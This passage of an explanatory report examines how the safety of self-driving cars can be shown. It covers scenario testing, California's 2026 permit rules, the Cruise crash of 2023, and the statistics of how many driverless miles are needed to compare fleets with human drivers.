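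No tester can try every combination of gap and speed. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and they count fewer cases as similar when the risk is high. This lets them state a level of confidence for the whole competency, but the result depends heavily on the assumption. In the cut-in example, they assume there is no chance of a hidden failure near a passed case. Learned software can fail a case similar to one it passed, and the second stage of their trial found a fault that appeared only when two cars were in a particular position relative to each other.

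They justify testing ordinary skills by citing a study in which over 90% of crashes of automated vehicles involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. The finding is a useful reply to Cummings's emphasis on corner cases, but it doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe. If 98% of miles were ordinary (an invented share) and 90% of crashes happened on those miles, the crash rate on the other miles would be more than five times as high.

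#### The driving intelligence test

In the second stage, the car drives whole trips through simulated traffic, where other drivers sometimes fail to notice a vehicle near them. Dangerous moments would still be too rare to study, so the simulation makes them more frequent and then corrects for having done so. The estimated crash rate per trip is

R = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / n

over n trips, where a is 1 if the trip ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The weight w is the trip's natural probability divided by its probability in the test.

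Suppose, using invented figures, a dangerous cut-in happens on 1 in 10,000 real trips, and the simulation stages it on 1 in 10. Each trip with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.001. If the car makes 1,000 simulated trips, meets 100 cut-ins and crashes in 20 of them, R is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 2 crashes per 100,000 trips. Without the staging, testers would need about a million trips to meet as many cut-ins.

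The correction is sound only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. With simulated human drivers, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had tuned these drivers' errors to reproduce real crash statistics, so the close match is not an independent check.

#### What the tests found

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both stages to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in a simulation of the university's test town. The system passed 6 of 14 competencies, including following another car, stopping for traffic lights and yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks. It collided in 79% of cases when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and in 71% when an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane.

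Over about 3,500 laps of simulated traffic, the software had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier study of the same software, *TeraSim* (2025), estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Most of the drop in the multiple comes from the human benchmark, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. Both results show that the software is far from ready, but neither multiple is precise.

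The laps also exposed specific faults. In a small roundabout, when another car edged in at a certain position, the software replanned its route and froze. The Michigan team told the developers, who fixed the fault. The software also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because it ignored traffic signals when predicting how other vehicles would move. Driving on public roads alone might have revealed such faults only after a long time, and with real people in the other cars.

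Autoware is a research platform, so these results aren't evidence about Waymo or Tesla. The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running an older version of FSD on a physical track. In five cases a vehicle turned left across its path, and in five a child-sized dummy crossed the road. The car passed all ten, but a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. The team presents the trial only as a demonstration.

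#### What a pass would leave open

Even a perfect score would apply only to a narrow ODD. The assumed test conditions were daytime, sunny or cloudy weather, and a 30 mph speed limit. The 14 competencies relate to crash types that account for 63% of reported crashes in the surrounding county, and only one competency tests whether the car obeys a traffic signal.

For the Autoware tests, the researchers also gave the software the exact position of every object around it. The tests therefore measure only the quality of its decisions and can't reveal the perception failures that worry Cummings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding simulated sensor data, which would have to be realistic enough for the results to apply to real roads.

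Another gap is that neither stage tests what the car does after a crash, because the test ends when the car hits something.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise lost its driverless permits because of what one of its robotaxis did after a collision. Earlier in 2023, the company had claimed a lower collision rate than human drivers. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

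Cruise issued a recall the following month to change software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed in place. Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but it did more harm with a person under the car.

A crash rate is a poor way to find this kind of defect. The event counts as one pedestrian injury among all the fleet's miles, and in a count based on who was at fault, the first impact would count against the other driver. In a safety case, the event would disprove the sub-claim that the car behaves safely after a collision. Cruise could have tested that sub-claim on a track with a dummy, without waiting for a crash on the road.

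California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew Cruise's permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the part that showed the dragging. The DMV relied on Cruise for most of what it knew about the cars, and a regulator has less reason to trust a company's mileage, test results or safety case if the company has given a misleading account of one crash. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human, and General Motors, its owner, later closed the robotaxi service.

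Cruise's cars had already caused trouble that August by freezing at intersections, blocking emergency crews and colliding with a fire engine. State rules at the time allowed the DMV only to suspend or revoke a permit. The department instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily, two months before the dragging.

### How companies decide, and who checks

Scanlon, Kusano and their colleagues at Waymo acknowledge in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that when a company first deploys its cars, estimates of their safety rest entirely on testing.

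Waymo's published method groups hazards by whether they come from the system's design, the car's behaviour in traffic or the running of the service, and Waymo's staff judge whether any unreasonable risk remains in each group. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, organises its public safety case under five claims: that its system is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. In their review of company methods, Liu and colleagues add that Aurora bases its driving-behaviour work on two ISO standards, one for malfunctions and the other for systems that are inadequate even when nothing has broken.

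Both companies decide internally when to remove the driver. Liu and colleagues find that such disclosures are limited and that outsiders mostly can't see the test protocols. Outsiders can therefore read the outline of the argument but can rarely check whether the evidence supports it.

Progress reports can also make a safety case look more like a checklist than it is. In September 2026 the truck developer Kodiak announced that its case for driverless long-haul work was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That figure measures how much of the work is finished, not how safe the trucks are. If the remaining 7% includes the evidence that a truck can stop safely after a tyre bursts, the main claim is not yet supported.

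### California's staged permits

California now requires both a safety case and a minimum number of miles. Its new rules, which the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, make a company test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can deploy driverless vehicles. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the mileage for deployment and for later changes, and the Assembly's briefing gives the mileage for the earlier stage:

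| Vehicle | Test miles with a safety driver | Driverless test miles | Test miles to amend a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

Truck developers can drive up to 400,000 miles of each half-million in other states if they supply the reports that California requires.

The thresholds for cars are low. Waymo's fleet, at its July pace of 4 million miles a week, would drive 50,000 miles in about two hours. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, so a record without one is almost no evidence about injury risk. The miles can still show whether the car works on the streets where the company wants to use it, and they would reveal a system as crash-prone as Autoware.

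In its safety case, a company must describe how it has dealt with malfunctions, inadequate functions, AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operation. It must also submit a year of federal crash reports and records of hard braking during tests and of cars that got stuck in traffic. The DMV may consult outside experts and ask for more information. But the rules call for a description of the safety case and its evidence, so how closely the DMV checks them depends on what it chooses to request. The company also certifies its own test mileage.

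#### Enlarging the ODD in California

A company that wants to enlarge its ODD needs an amended permit. It must update its safety case, using data from road tests or simulation, and drive the additional test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain". The rule for cars doesn't specify how many of those miles must fall in the new conditions. If the imaginary robotaxi company added snow to its ODD and 2% of its 25,000 miles were snowy, it would have driven 500 miles in snow. A careful reviewer would find that inadequate, but the company would have met the mileage figure.

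The rules also require each company to certify that it has designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD. This is hard to promise for limits such as rain or standing water, which a car may struggle to detect. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that seven kinds of change require an amended permit, including a change in the days of operation. Companies may have to plan ordinary business decisions around the approval process.

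The DMV can now also impose partial restrictions. It can cut a fleet's size or hours, remove roads or weather conditions from its ODD, or require a person in the car again. In August 2023, it lacked these powers and had to negotiate a cut with Cruise instead of ordering one.

The Teamsters union sued the DMV in August 2026 to have the truck rules repealed, and Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck-testing permits days later (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

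### Rules elsewhere

At least 26 other states have less prescriptive frameworks, according to a lawyer interviewed for FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* Texas is an important one because Waymo, Tesla and Aurora all operate there. Under a 2025 Texas law, a company needs state authorization before it carries passengers or freight without a driver. The company must state in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. This is mainly self-certification. The law sets no minimum mileage, either for the first authorization or for a wider ODD, and doesn't require a safety case. Texas can restrict or withdraw an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public, so most of its control comes after launch.

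Federal law has required even less before launch. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reported in October 2024 that no federal regulations dealt specifically with self-driving vehicles. The cars had to meet the safety standards for all passenger vehicles, and NHTSA's guidelines on automated driving were voluntary. Under that system, a company could add snow or freeways to its ODD without showing federal officials anything. The SGO produces reports only after crashes.

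Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan project, told Krisher that the government should create a national driving test for these vehicles. It would cover basic skills such as turning left without a green arrow and yielding to a small pedestrian. He argued that a company confident enough to deploy a large fleet should find such a test easy, but acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash. Koopman's proposal would rely more on engineering standards and less on a single test, but the two are compatible, since a test result can serve as evidence in a safety case.

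Britain uses a stricter comparison than is usual in the American debate. Its Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, calls for safety principles that would make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", whereas Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. The Act requires government authorization, and each authorization specifies where and in what circumstances a vehicle may drive itself, so a company can't expand its ODD on its own. The Act contains no mileage threshold and leaves the detailed evidence to regulations, which the government planned to have in place in 2027.

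Many countries adopt the United Nations' vehicle rules, but the United States relies on self-certification. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving that combined a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, tests, and monitoring after launch. Like the British Act, it requires safety to be shown for a particular ODD, and an outside authority must check the manufacturer's argument before the vehicles go on sale.

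## How many miles would be enough

The mileage figures in this debate range from the 50,000 test miles in California's rules to the 250 million that Cummings wanted before any comparison with human drivers. The right number depends on how rare the event being measured is, how much safer the cars are than human drivers, and how much certainty the decision requires.

### What a clean record can rule out

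Take a fleet that has had no failures, where a failure might be a crash, an injury or a death. Suppose that failures follow a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then

P = e^(−λn).

A dangerous fleet can have a clean record by luck, so statisticians ask which failure rates would produce one less than 5% of the time. Setting P to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or roughly

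λ = 3/n.

If a fleet drives a given number of miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is three divided by that number of miles. At that rate, a fleet would average three failures over the same distance, and would have none about one time in 20. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the clean record alone can't show that.

Tesla claims zero notable incidents in 380,000 driverless miles, which gives an upper bound of 3/0.38, or about 7.9 incidents per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 3.77 per million miles. Even if "notable" covered every injury, Tesla's record would be compatible with cars that had injury crashes twice as often as human drivers. According to Compton, Ashok Elluswamy also told investors that the record showed cars could drive safely with cameras alone, without lidar or detailed maps, but 380,000 miles is far too few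 to show that.

About 800,000 clean miles would lower the bound to Waymo's human benchmark. Tesla later recorded 3.1 million driverless miles without an injury, by its own narrow definition. That gives a bound of about 1 per million miles, a third of the human rate in Tesla's comparison.

### Kalra and Paddock's three questions

The best-known mileage figures come from *Driving to safety*, by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016), which used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to the human average. In the paper's example, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet would take about 16 months at its July 2026 pace of 4 million miles a week.

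The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and three raise it to about 711 million. The requirement also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. With no deaths, that level would require only about 64 million miles, while 99% would require 422 million.

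They also asked how many miles it would take to estimate a fleet's failure rate to within 20%, and how many to show that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers really is safer:

| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate at most the human one, given no failures? | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
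| Is a fleet that is 20% safer really safer? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of a failure-rate estimate depends on the number of failures. With x failures, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the rate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 failures. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would have fewer deaths per mile, so it would need to drive even more miles.

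For the comparison with human drivers, let h be the human rate and f the fleet's true rate. The required mileage is

n = f × (2.49 / (h − f))².

The 2.49 combines two requirements. If the fleet is no safer than people, the test has only a 5% chance of wrongly finding that it is. If the fleet is safer by the stated amount, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). With about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, the test would miss a real 20% improvement half the time.

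Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the miles needed to detect it, so small improvements are very hard to prove. If the cars reduced deaths by 5%, confirming it would take 215 billion miles. Large improvements take far fewer miles, so the claim that nobody can "drive their way to safety" is too broad when applied to injuries.

The warning was fair in 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the largest fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, and that Paddock said even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Kalra and Paddock disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, and wrote that neither the spouse nor Google had influenced the work.

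### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Researchers at Waymo later repeated the calculation for a range of improvements. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, estimated how many miles a fleet would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

| Crash outcome | Fleet's rate is 75% of the human rate | 50% | 25% | 10% |
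|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 66 million | 15 million | 5.7 million | 3.5 million |
| Serious injury or death | 1.07 billion | 240 million | 93 million | 56 million |
| Death | 6.4 billion | 1.5 billion | 560 million | 340 million |

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, and their injury crash rate is 18% of its benchmark. A few million miles would have been enough to detect a difference that large. The roughly 182 injury crashes are also enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. Chance can't explain an 82% reduction over that distance, but a flaw in the benchmark could still make the reduction look larger than it is.

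Waymo's count of about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths is small, but the upper end of its 95% range is about 9, which would still be 85% below the benchmark.

Results from a single city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, meaning it counted none. In an earlier update, Waymo calculated that typical drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over its first 5.4 million miles there. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have no serious-injury crashes over that distance about 30% of the time. The 86% reduction in injury crashes over the same miles was statistically significant.

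It is still hard to show a difference in death rates. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have at most one death over that distance about a fifth of the time. Even if Waymo's true death rate were a tenth of the human rate, the table suggests that Waymo would need 340 million miles to have a good chance of proving a difference.

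The expected number also depends on the benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues count each vehicle's involvement in a fatal crash instead of deaths, and they exclude freeways. At their rates for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, human drivers covering Waymo's miles would have had seven or eight such involvements. One involvement for Waymo would be strong evidence of an advantage, but three would be borderline, so the conclusion is still weak because one or two crashes could change it so much.

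*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answered in January that we don't know. That is still a fair answer about deaths and about companies that have driven few driverless miles, but it is hard to defend for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates.

### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

The 3/n bound assumes a constant risk, but a fleet's risk changes from street to street and hour to hour. The bound can still be valid for the average over the conditions in which the fleet drove, but it is much weaker for any one of them. If a fleet has no failures in 100 million miles, and 1% of those miles are near schools, the upper bound on the failure rate near schools is 3 per million miles, 100 times the overall bound.

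The formula also treats failures as independent, which may be wrong for a fleet whose cars all run the same software. If faulty map updates caused crashes in groups of five, n miles without a crash would limit the rate of groups to 3/n, but the rate of crashes could be as high as 15/n. Human drivers' mistakes are more independent of one another, so this problem affects estimates for driverless cars more than estimates for human drivers.

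#### What counts as a failure

The definition of failure can change the result more than millions of extra miles would. For human drivers on San Francisco's surface streets, Scanlon and colleagues give these rates per million miles:

| Definition of failure | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|
| Vehicle in a fatal crash | 0.04 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.79 |
| Police-reported crash | 5.86 |
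| Any damage or injury | 10.5 or 17.6 |

The last row has two values because researchers disagree about how many minor crashes go unreported. Scanlon and colleagues also cite a study that used driving recordings and insurance data, mostly from ride-hailing drivers in the city. It found 64.9 crashes per million miles, although its threshold for a crash was unclear.

Fortune cited Electrek's estimate that Tesla's mostly monitored robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, or about 17.5 times per million miles. The two national estimates for human drivers, which count crashes with any damage or injury, are 8.9 and 19.8 per million miles. Depending on which estimate is used, Tesla's rate was either about twice the human rate or slightly below it.

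A company should define a notable incident before it starts counting. If it decides afterwards which incidents were notable, it can have a clean record over any distance.

#### A moving benchmark

Human drivers' death rate also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. By 2022 it had risen to about 1.33, according to the national totals that Scanlon and colleagues give. At that rate, the cars would have needed 225 million miles to pass the test instead of 275 million, because people were driving more dangerously.

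### What a software release does to the count

A fleet's software changes often. Kalra and Paddock expected developers to improve their cars during testing, and warned that these changes could require still more miles.

Suppose a company replaces its software every six weeks while driving 4 million miles a week. Each version then drives 24 million miles. At Waymo's current rate, it would have about 16 injury crashes, compared with about 90 at the human benchmark rate, so one version's miles can be enough to show a large advantage in injuries. But even if there were no deaths in those 24 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

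Even for injuries, a modest rise in the crash rate is hard to detect. If a software update doubled Waymo's injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, detecting the change would take about 18 million miles according to Kalra and Paddock's formula, or less than five weeks of driving. If the update raised the rate by only 20%, detecting it would take about 277 million miles, or well over a year of driving, and Waymo would have replaced the software long before then.

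A pooled total hides such changes. If a fleet drives 250 million miles at 0.67 injury crashes per million, then 4 million miles on a version with twice that rate, the pooled rate rises only to 0.68.

#### Carrying the old miles forward

If every update reset the mile count to zero, no company could show anything about rare crashes. Companies would also have a reason to delay safety fixes to protect their records. Most updates leave much of a system unchanged, so throwing away all the earlier evidence would be wasteful.

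Waymo's results also give some support for using earlier miles to predict later ones. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark at about 170 million miles, and the same reduction at 271 million. The reduction over the 100 million miles in between must therefore have been close to 82%, as the earlier record would have predicted.

Miles driven with an earlier version of the system can't reveal a fault that a new version introduces. A small change to the code can greatly affect how the car behaves, as Cruise's rule for pulling over after a collision showed. A new sensor can also have a large effect.

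A compromise is to count each old mile as a fraction of a new one. Take a fleet with no deaths in 250 million miles on earlier versions and none in 20 million on the current one:

| Value of an old mile | Effective miles | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 15 |
| 0.5 | 145 million | 2.1 |
| 1 | 270 million | 1.1 |

The result depends almost entirely on the fraction, and engineers can't work it out from the mileage. They have to justify it by explaining what changed and what else the change could affect.

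As Waymo argues, the record can also serve as evidence about the company's release process. The unit of evidence is then a release, not a mile. If a company has shipped 30 versions and none has turned out to be dangerous, then by the same 3/n rule, up to about 10% of the versions its process produces could still be dangerous. A company with many miles can therefore have a fairly short record of releases, and that record is weaker still because a slightly worse version may have gone unnoticed.

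### Proof that requires deployment

Koopman and Wagner describe a cyclic dependency in which a company must judge a car safe before it has any driverless miles. The problem is especially severe when the evidence for safety is mileage. Understanding Robots argues that even tens of millions of miles on a private track wouldn't solve it, because public roads are far less predictable.

Waymo's mileage hasn't solved the problem Kalra and Paddock raised. They argued that companies could not drive enough miles before release, and nearly all of the evidence about Waymo's injury rate came afterward.

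Testing a fleet by deploying it would also involve deaths. In Kalra and Paddock's example of a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, about 99 people would die during the 11 billion miles of the test. About 124 would die if humans drove the same distance, so the test would save lives if the fleet really were safer. If the fleet were 20% more dangerous, about 148 would die, although a regulator would probably stop the test early.

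*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 blog post by Schneier, contrasts two medical analogies. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times compared driverless cars to a treatment so effective that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. A writer who co-wrote a book on automated driving replied that a drug trial with as many deaths and injuries would have been halted. Schneier finds both arguments compelling.

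The objection about deaths is statistically weak, because a drug trial compares deaths among treated patients with deaths among the others. A cancer drug can succeed even if some patients who take it die. An objection about consent is stronger, since patients agree to join a trial and pedestrians don't. The neurosurgeon's argument is also limited, because a trial that ends early supports only the drug that doctors tested. Likewise, Waymo's results don't show that another company's cars are safe.

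Delay also leads to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that releasing cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but someone still has to show that the cars are slightly better. If that meant 10% fewer deaths, confirming it would take about 51 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula.

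### Staged release, near misses and simulation

#### Staged release

A company can limit the harm by starting with a few cars and adding more as the evidence improves. Kalra and Paddock recommended regulations that change as results come in, and pilot studies in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability.

Small early stages are likely to reveal a very dangerous system, but they can miss one that would do serious harm in a large fleet. A car with ten times the human injury crash rate in Waymo's benchmark would have about four injury crashes, on average, in 100,000 driverless miles, and only a 2% chance of having none. A car with twice the human rate would have a 47% chance of having no injury crashes over the same distance.

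The company usually chooses the stages, and it may choose easy ones. Understanding Robots reports that Zoox's free public rides in San Francisco all start at one storefront and end at one of about a dozen hand-picked destinations. Success on those routes might not carry over to the rest of the city. Also, if a company checks its results repeatedly and expands as soon as its count looks good, a bad system gets several chances to pass by luck, so the company needs to set its stopping rules in advance.

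Understanding Robots treats Tesla's decision to expand its driverless fleet as a credible signal that Tesla believes its technology is safe enough. The signal probably is credible, since a serious crash would be expensive for the company. But it is evidence only of Tesla's confidence, and outsiders still need the data behind that confidence.

#### Near misses

Near misses, hard braking and minor crashes are leading indicators, meaning they can indicate a risk of serious crashes before any happen. They are common enough to measure quickly. A fleet with one near miss per 10,000 miles will have the 96 events needed for a 20% margin of error after 960,000 miles. Measuring the rate of deaths with the same precision takes 8.8 billion miles.

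The weakness is in converting an injury-crash rate into a fatal-crash rate, because the ratio between them varies by place even for human drivers. Based on the corrected figures from Scanlon and colleagues, San Francisco has about 148 vehicles in injury crashes for each one in a fatal crash, while Phoenix's county has about 75. A driverless fleet has a different mix of crashes from either, and there have been too few deaths to know its ratio.

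A software update can also change the ratio of near misses to collisions. If the new software brakes earlier for every pedestrian it detects, near misses fall, but collisions with pedestrians it doesn't detect continue at the same rate. A car that fails to detect someone may also record no near miss when it passes a few inches away. Investigators need to know why near misses fell before they treat the change as an improvement.

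#### Simulation

Simulation is especially useful for comparing software versions because engineers can run each one through the same dangerous situations before release. Road miles accumulate too slowly for that comparison.

If the miles are simulated, the 3/n bound applies to the simulated world. Driving 10 billion simulated miles without a death gives an upper bound of 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles, about 1/36 of the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If the simulator makes pedestrians slightly too predictable or the cameras slightly too sharp, the real rate could be many times higher, and another 10 billion miles would contain the same error. Engineers can check a simulator against common events such as hard braking. To check its predictions about deaths directly, they would need the real record of deaths that simulation was supposed to replace.

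## Whether a record in one city holds in another

The mileage formulas assume that future miles will resemble past ones, and in a new city they may not. A fleet's overall crash rate depends on the share of miles it drives in each condition and its crash rate in each. Moving to a new city can change those shares or rates, or add a condition for which the company has no crash rate.

### How a change of city changes the risk

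The mix of road users mainly affects how often the car meets each kind of situation. If twice as many people cycle in the new city, the car passes cyclists about twice as often, and it will probably hit more of them even if it handles each one as well as before. A company can estimate this change beforehand from traffic counts.

Road geometry and signal timing affect the rates. An ODD statement lists a left turn across oncoming traffic as a single entry, but the car can detect approaching vehicles from far away on a flat grid and detects them late just below the crest of a hill. Where one street's light turns green soon after the other's turns red, more late drivers are still in the junction when the robotaxi sets off.

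A driving habit that is legal in one city can be illegal in another because traffic rules differ. On an undivided road in Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus that is loading children. In Washington State, oncoming drivers don't have to stop if the road has three or more marked lanes.

Driving customs matter because the car has to predict what other people will do. If drivers in the new city squeeze into smaller gaps, a car that doesn't predict this may brake hard and get hit from behind. Customs are also hard to write into an ODD, since they can differ between cities with the same roads, signs and laws.

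A company can map a city before it opens there, but it must also learn about closures and roadworks as they happen. Waymo had trouble with this when it added freeways, a new type of road, in cities where it already operated. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

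Waymo then restricted freeway driving again, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and began resuming the service on 25 June. Waymo has driven more in Phoenix than in any other city, but few of those miles were on freeways. The Phoenix repair also didn't prevent the Bay Area failures, in which the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

### Driving models moved between cities

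Researchers can isolate the effect of changing cities by training a driving model in one city and testing it in another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate human drivers in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Each test was a nine-second scene in which a vehicle had to reach a set point.

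The Boston model succeeded in 42% of the Singapore scenes. It left the road in 36%, collided in about 4% (some scenes had both failures) and ran out of time in most of the rest. A model trained in Singapore failed in 63% of the Boston scenes. In one of these, it kept to the left and met another vehicle head-on.

The change of city explains only part of these failures. A model that the researchers trained on 3,200 scenes of human driving in Singapore succeeded in just 55% of the Singapore tests. The change of city therefore lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points, and most of the remaining failures came from a model that was already weak.

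Wang and colleagues then adapted the Boston model without using any human driving data from Singapore. They built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, in which copies of the model drove every vehicle. The model gained points for reaching its goal and lost points for colliding, leaving the road, or straying far from the human driving patterns it had learned in Boston.

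After a billion simulated steps, the success rate was between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version the researchers chose. The share of scenes in which a vehicle left the road fell from 36% to 0.9%, and the share with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Adding Singapore's human driving data to the training improved the results only modestly.

The same kind of practice in simulated Boston traffic helped the model much less in Singapore. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a model learns this way is largely specific to the city. This is evidence against the idea that more practice anywhere makes a car ready everywhere, although Tesla's training data come from many cities and the study's came from one.

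Other work they review supports this conclusion. UniTraj, a 2024 comparison of models that predict how traffic will move, found that even leading models trained on large datasets perform poorly in new cities. RoCA, a 2025 study of models that plan a car's path, found that collision rates rose substantially when models were used in a new city without adaptation. The British developer Wayve reports that its large model can drive in an unfamiliar city if it is similar enough to those in the training data, but that the model still needs local examples where traffic patterns are distinctly different.

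None of these results measures a commercial fleet. In the Singapore experiment, the simulator gave the model the positions of nearby vehicles and the road layout, so the experiment didn't test cameras or lidar. Even the adapted model's 0.7% collision rate would mean a collision about every 20 minutes of driving. Wang and colleagues, whose first author has a grant from Waymo, say their results don't show readiness for deployment. But the experiment shows that a change of city can cause failures and that practice on a local map can prevent many of them before a car drives there.

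### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo starts by mapping a city and driving there under supervision. It then removes the safety driver and carries only employees, then invites members of the public, and finally opens the service to anyone with the app.

Mapping and supervised tests began in San Diego in early 2025, according to SanDiegoVille (2025). In the 8 July edition of *From the road* (2026), Waymo announced that driverless trips for employees would start soon there and in Denver, Las Vegas and Tampa. The first public riders in San Diego, Denver and Tampa followed in September, and Waymo reported that it offered driverless rides in 14 cities (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026), up from five ten months earlier (Wessling, *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities*, 2025).

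| City | Driverless trips for employees | First public riders | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Late 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| San Antonio | Late 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 |
| San Diego | Summer 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Tampa | Summer 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |

The later stages of opening a new city have become much shorter. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) covers four cities that opened together, including Dallas and San Antonio. In Dallas, more than five months passed between the first public riders and full opening, and in San Antonio, more than seven. In San Diego and Tampa, the gap was about one month. The early stages may not have shortened as much, since San Diego had well over a year of mapping and supervised driving before the employee trips.

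Waymo attributes the pace to experience. According to InsideEVs, it said in August 2025 that operating in at least five large cities had made its system adaptable to new ones. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) calls driverless launches "routine" and credits a "generalizable" system and an operational playbook. These are the company's own descriptions, but its early injury record in Atlanta gives them some support. That record was also far better than the human benchmark, so the low injury rate from older cities carried over to at least one new one.

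The employee stage is harder to assess because Waymo doesn't publish how many miles its cars drive during it. Ruling out an injury rate above the human benchmark takes roughly 800,000 miles without an injury crash. If the cars drive fewer miles than that, Waymo has to rely mainly on its record in other cities when it opens to the public.

Waymo planned to start in Denver and San Diego with only its Ojai minivans, which use its sixth-generation system, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Most of the published record comes from the fifth generation. If crash rates are higher in those cities, it will be hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the streets and how much from the new sensors and software.

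Waymo treats freeways as a separate step. In Dallas it opened its city-street service to everyone in August 2026 and planned to test driverless cars on freeways afterwards, according to the 4 August edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The 14 October edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced the full opening in the other three cities in the table and new trips to San Antonio's airport. Each step widens the ODD a little, so a problem is easier to trace than it would be if Waymo added everything at once.

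### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

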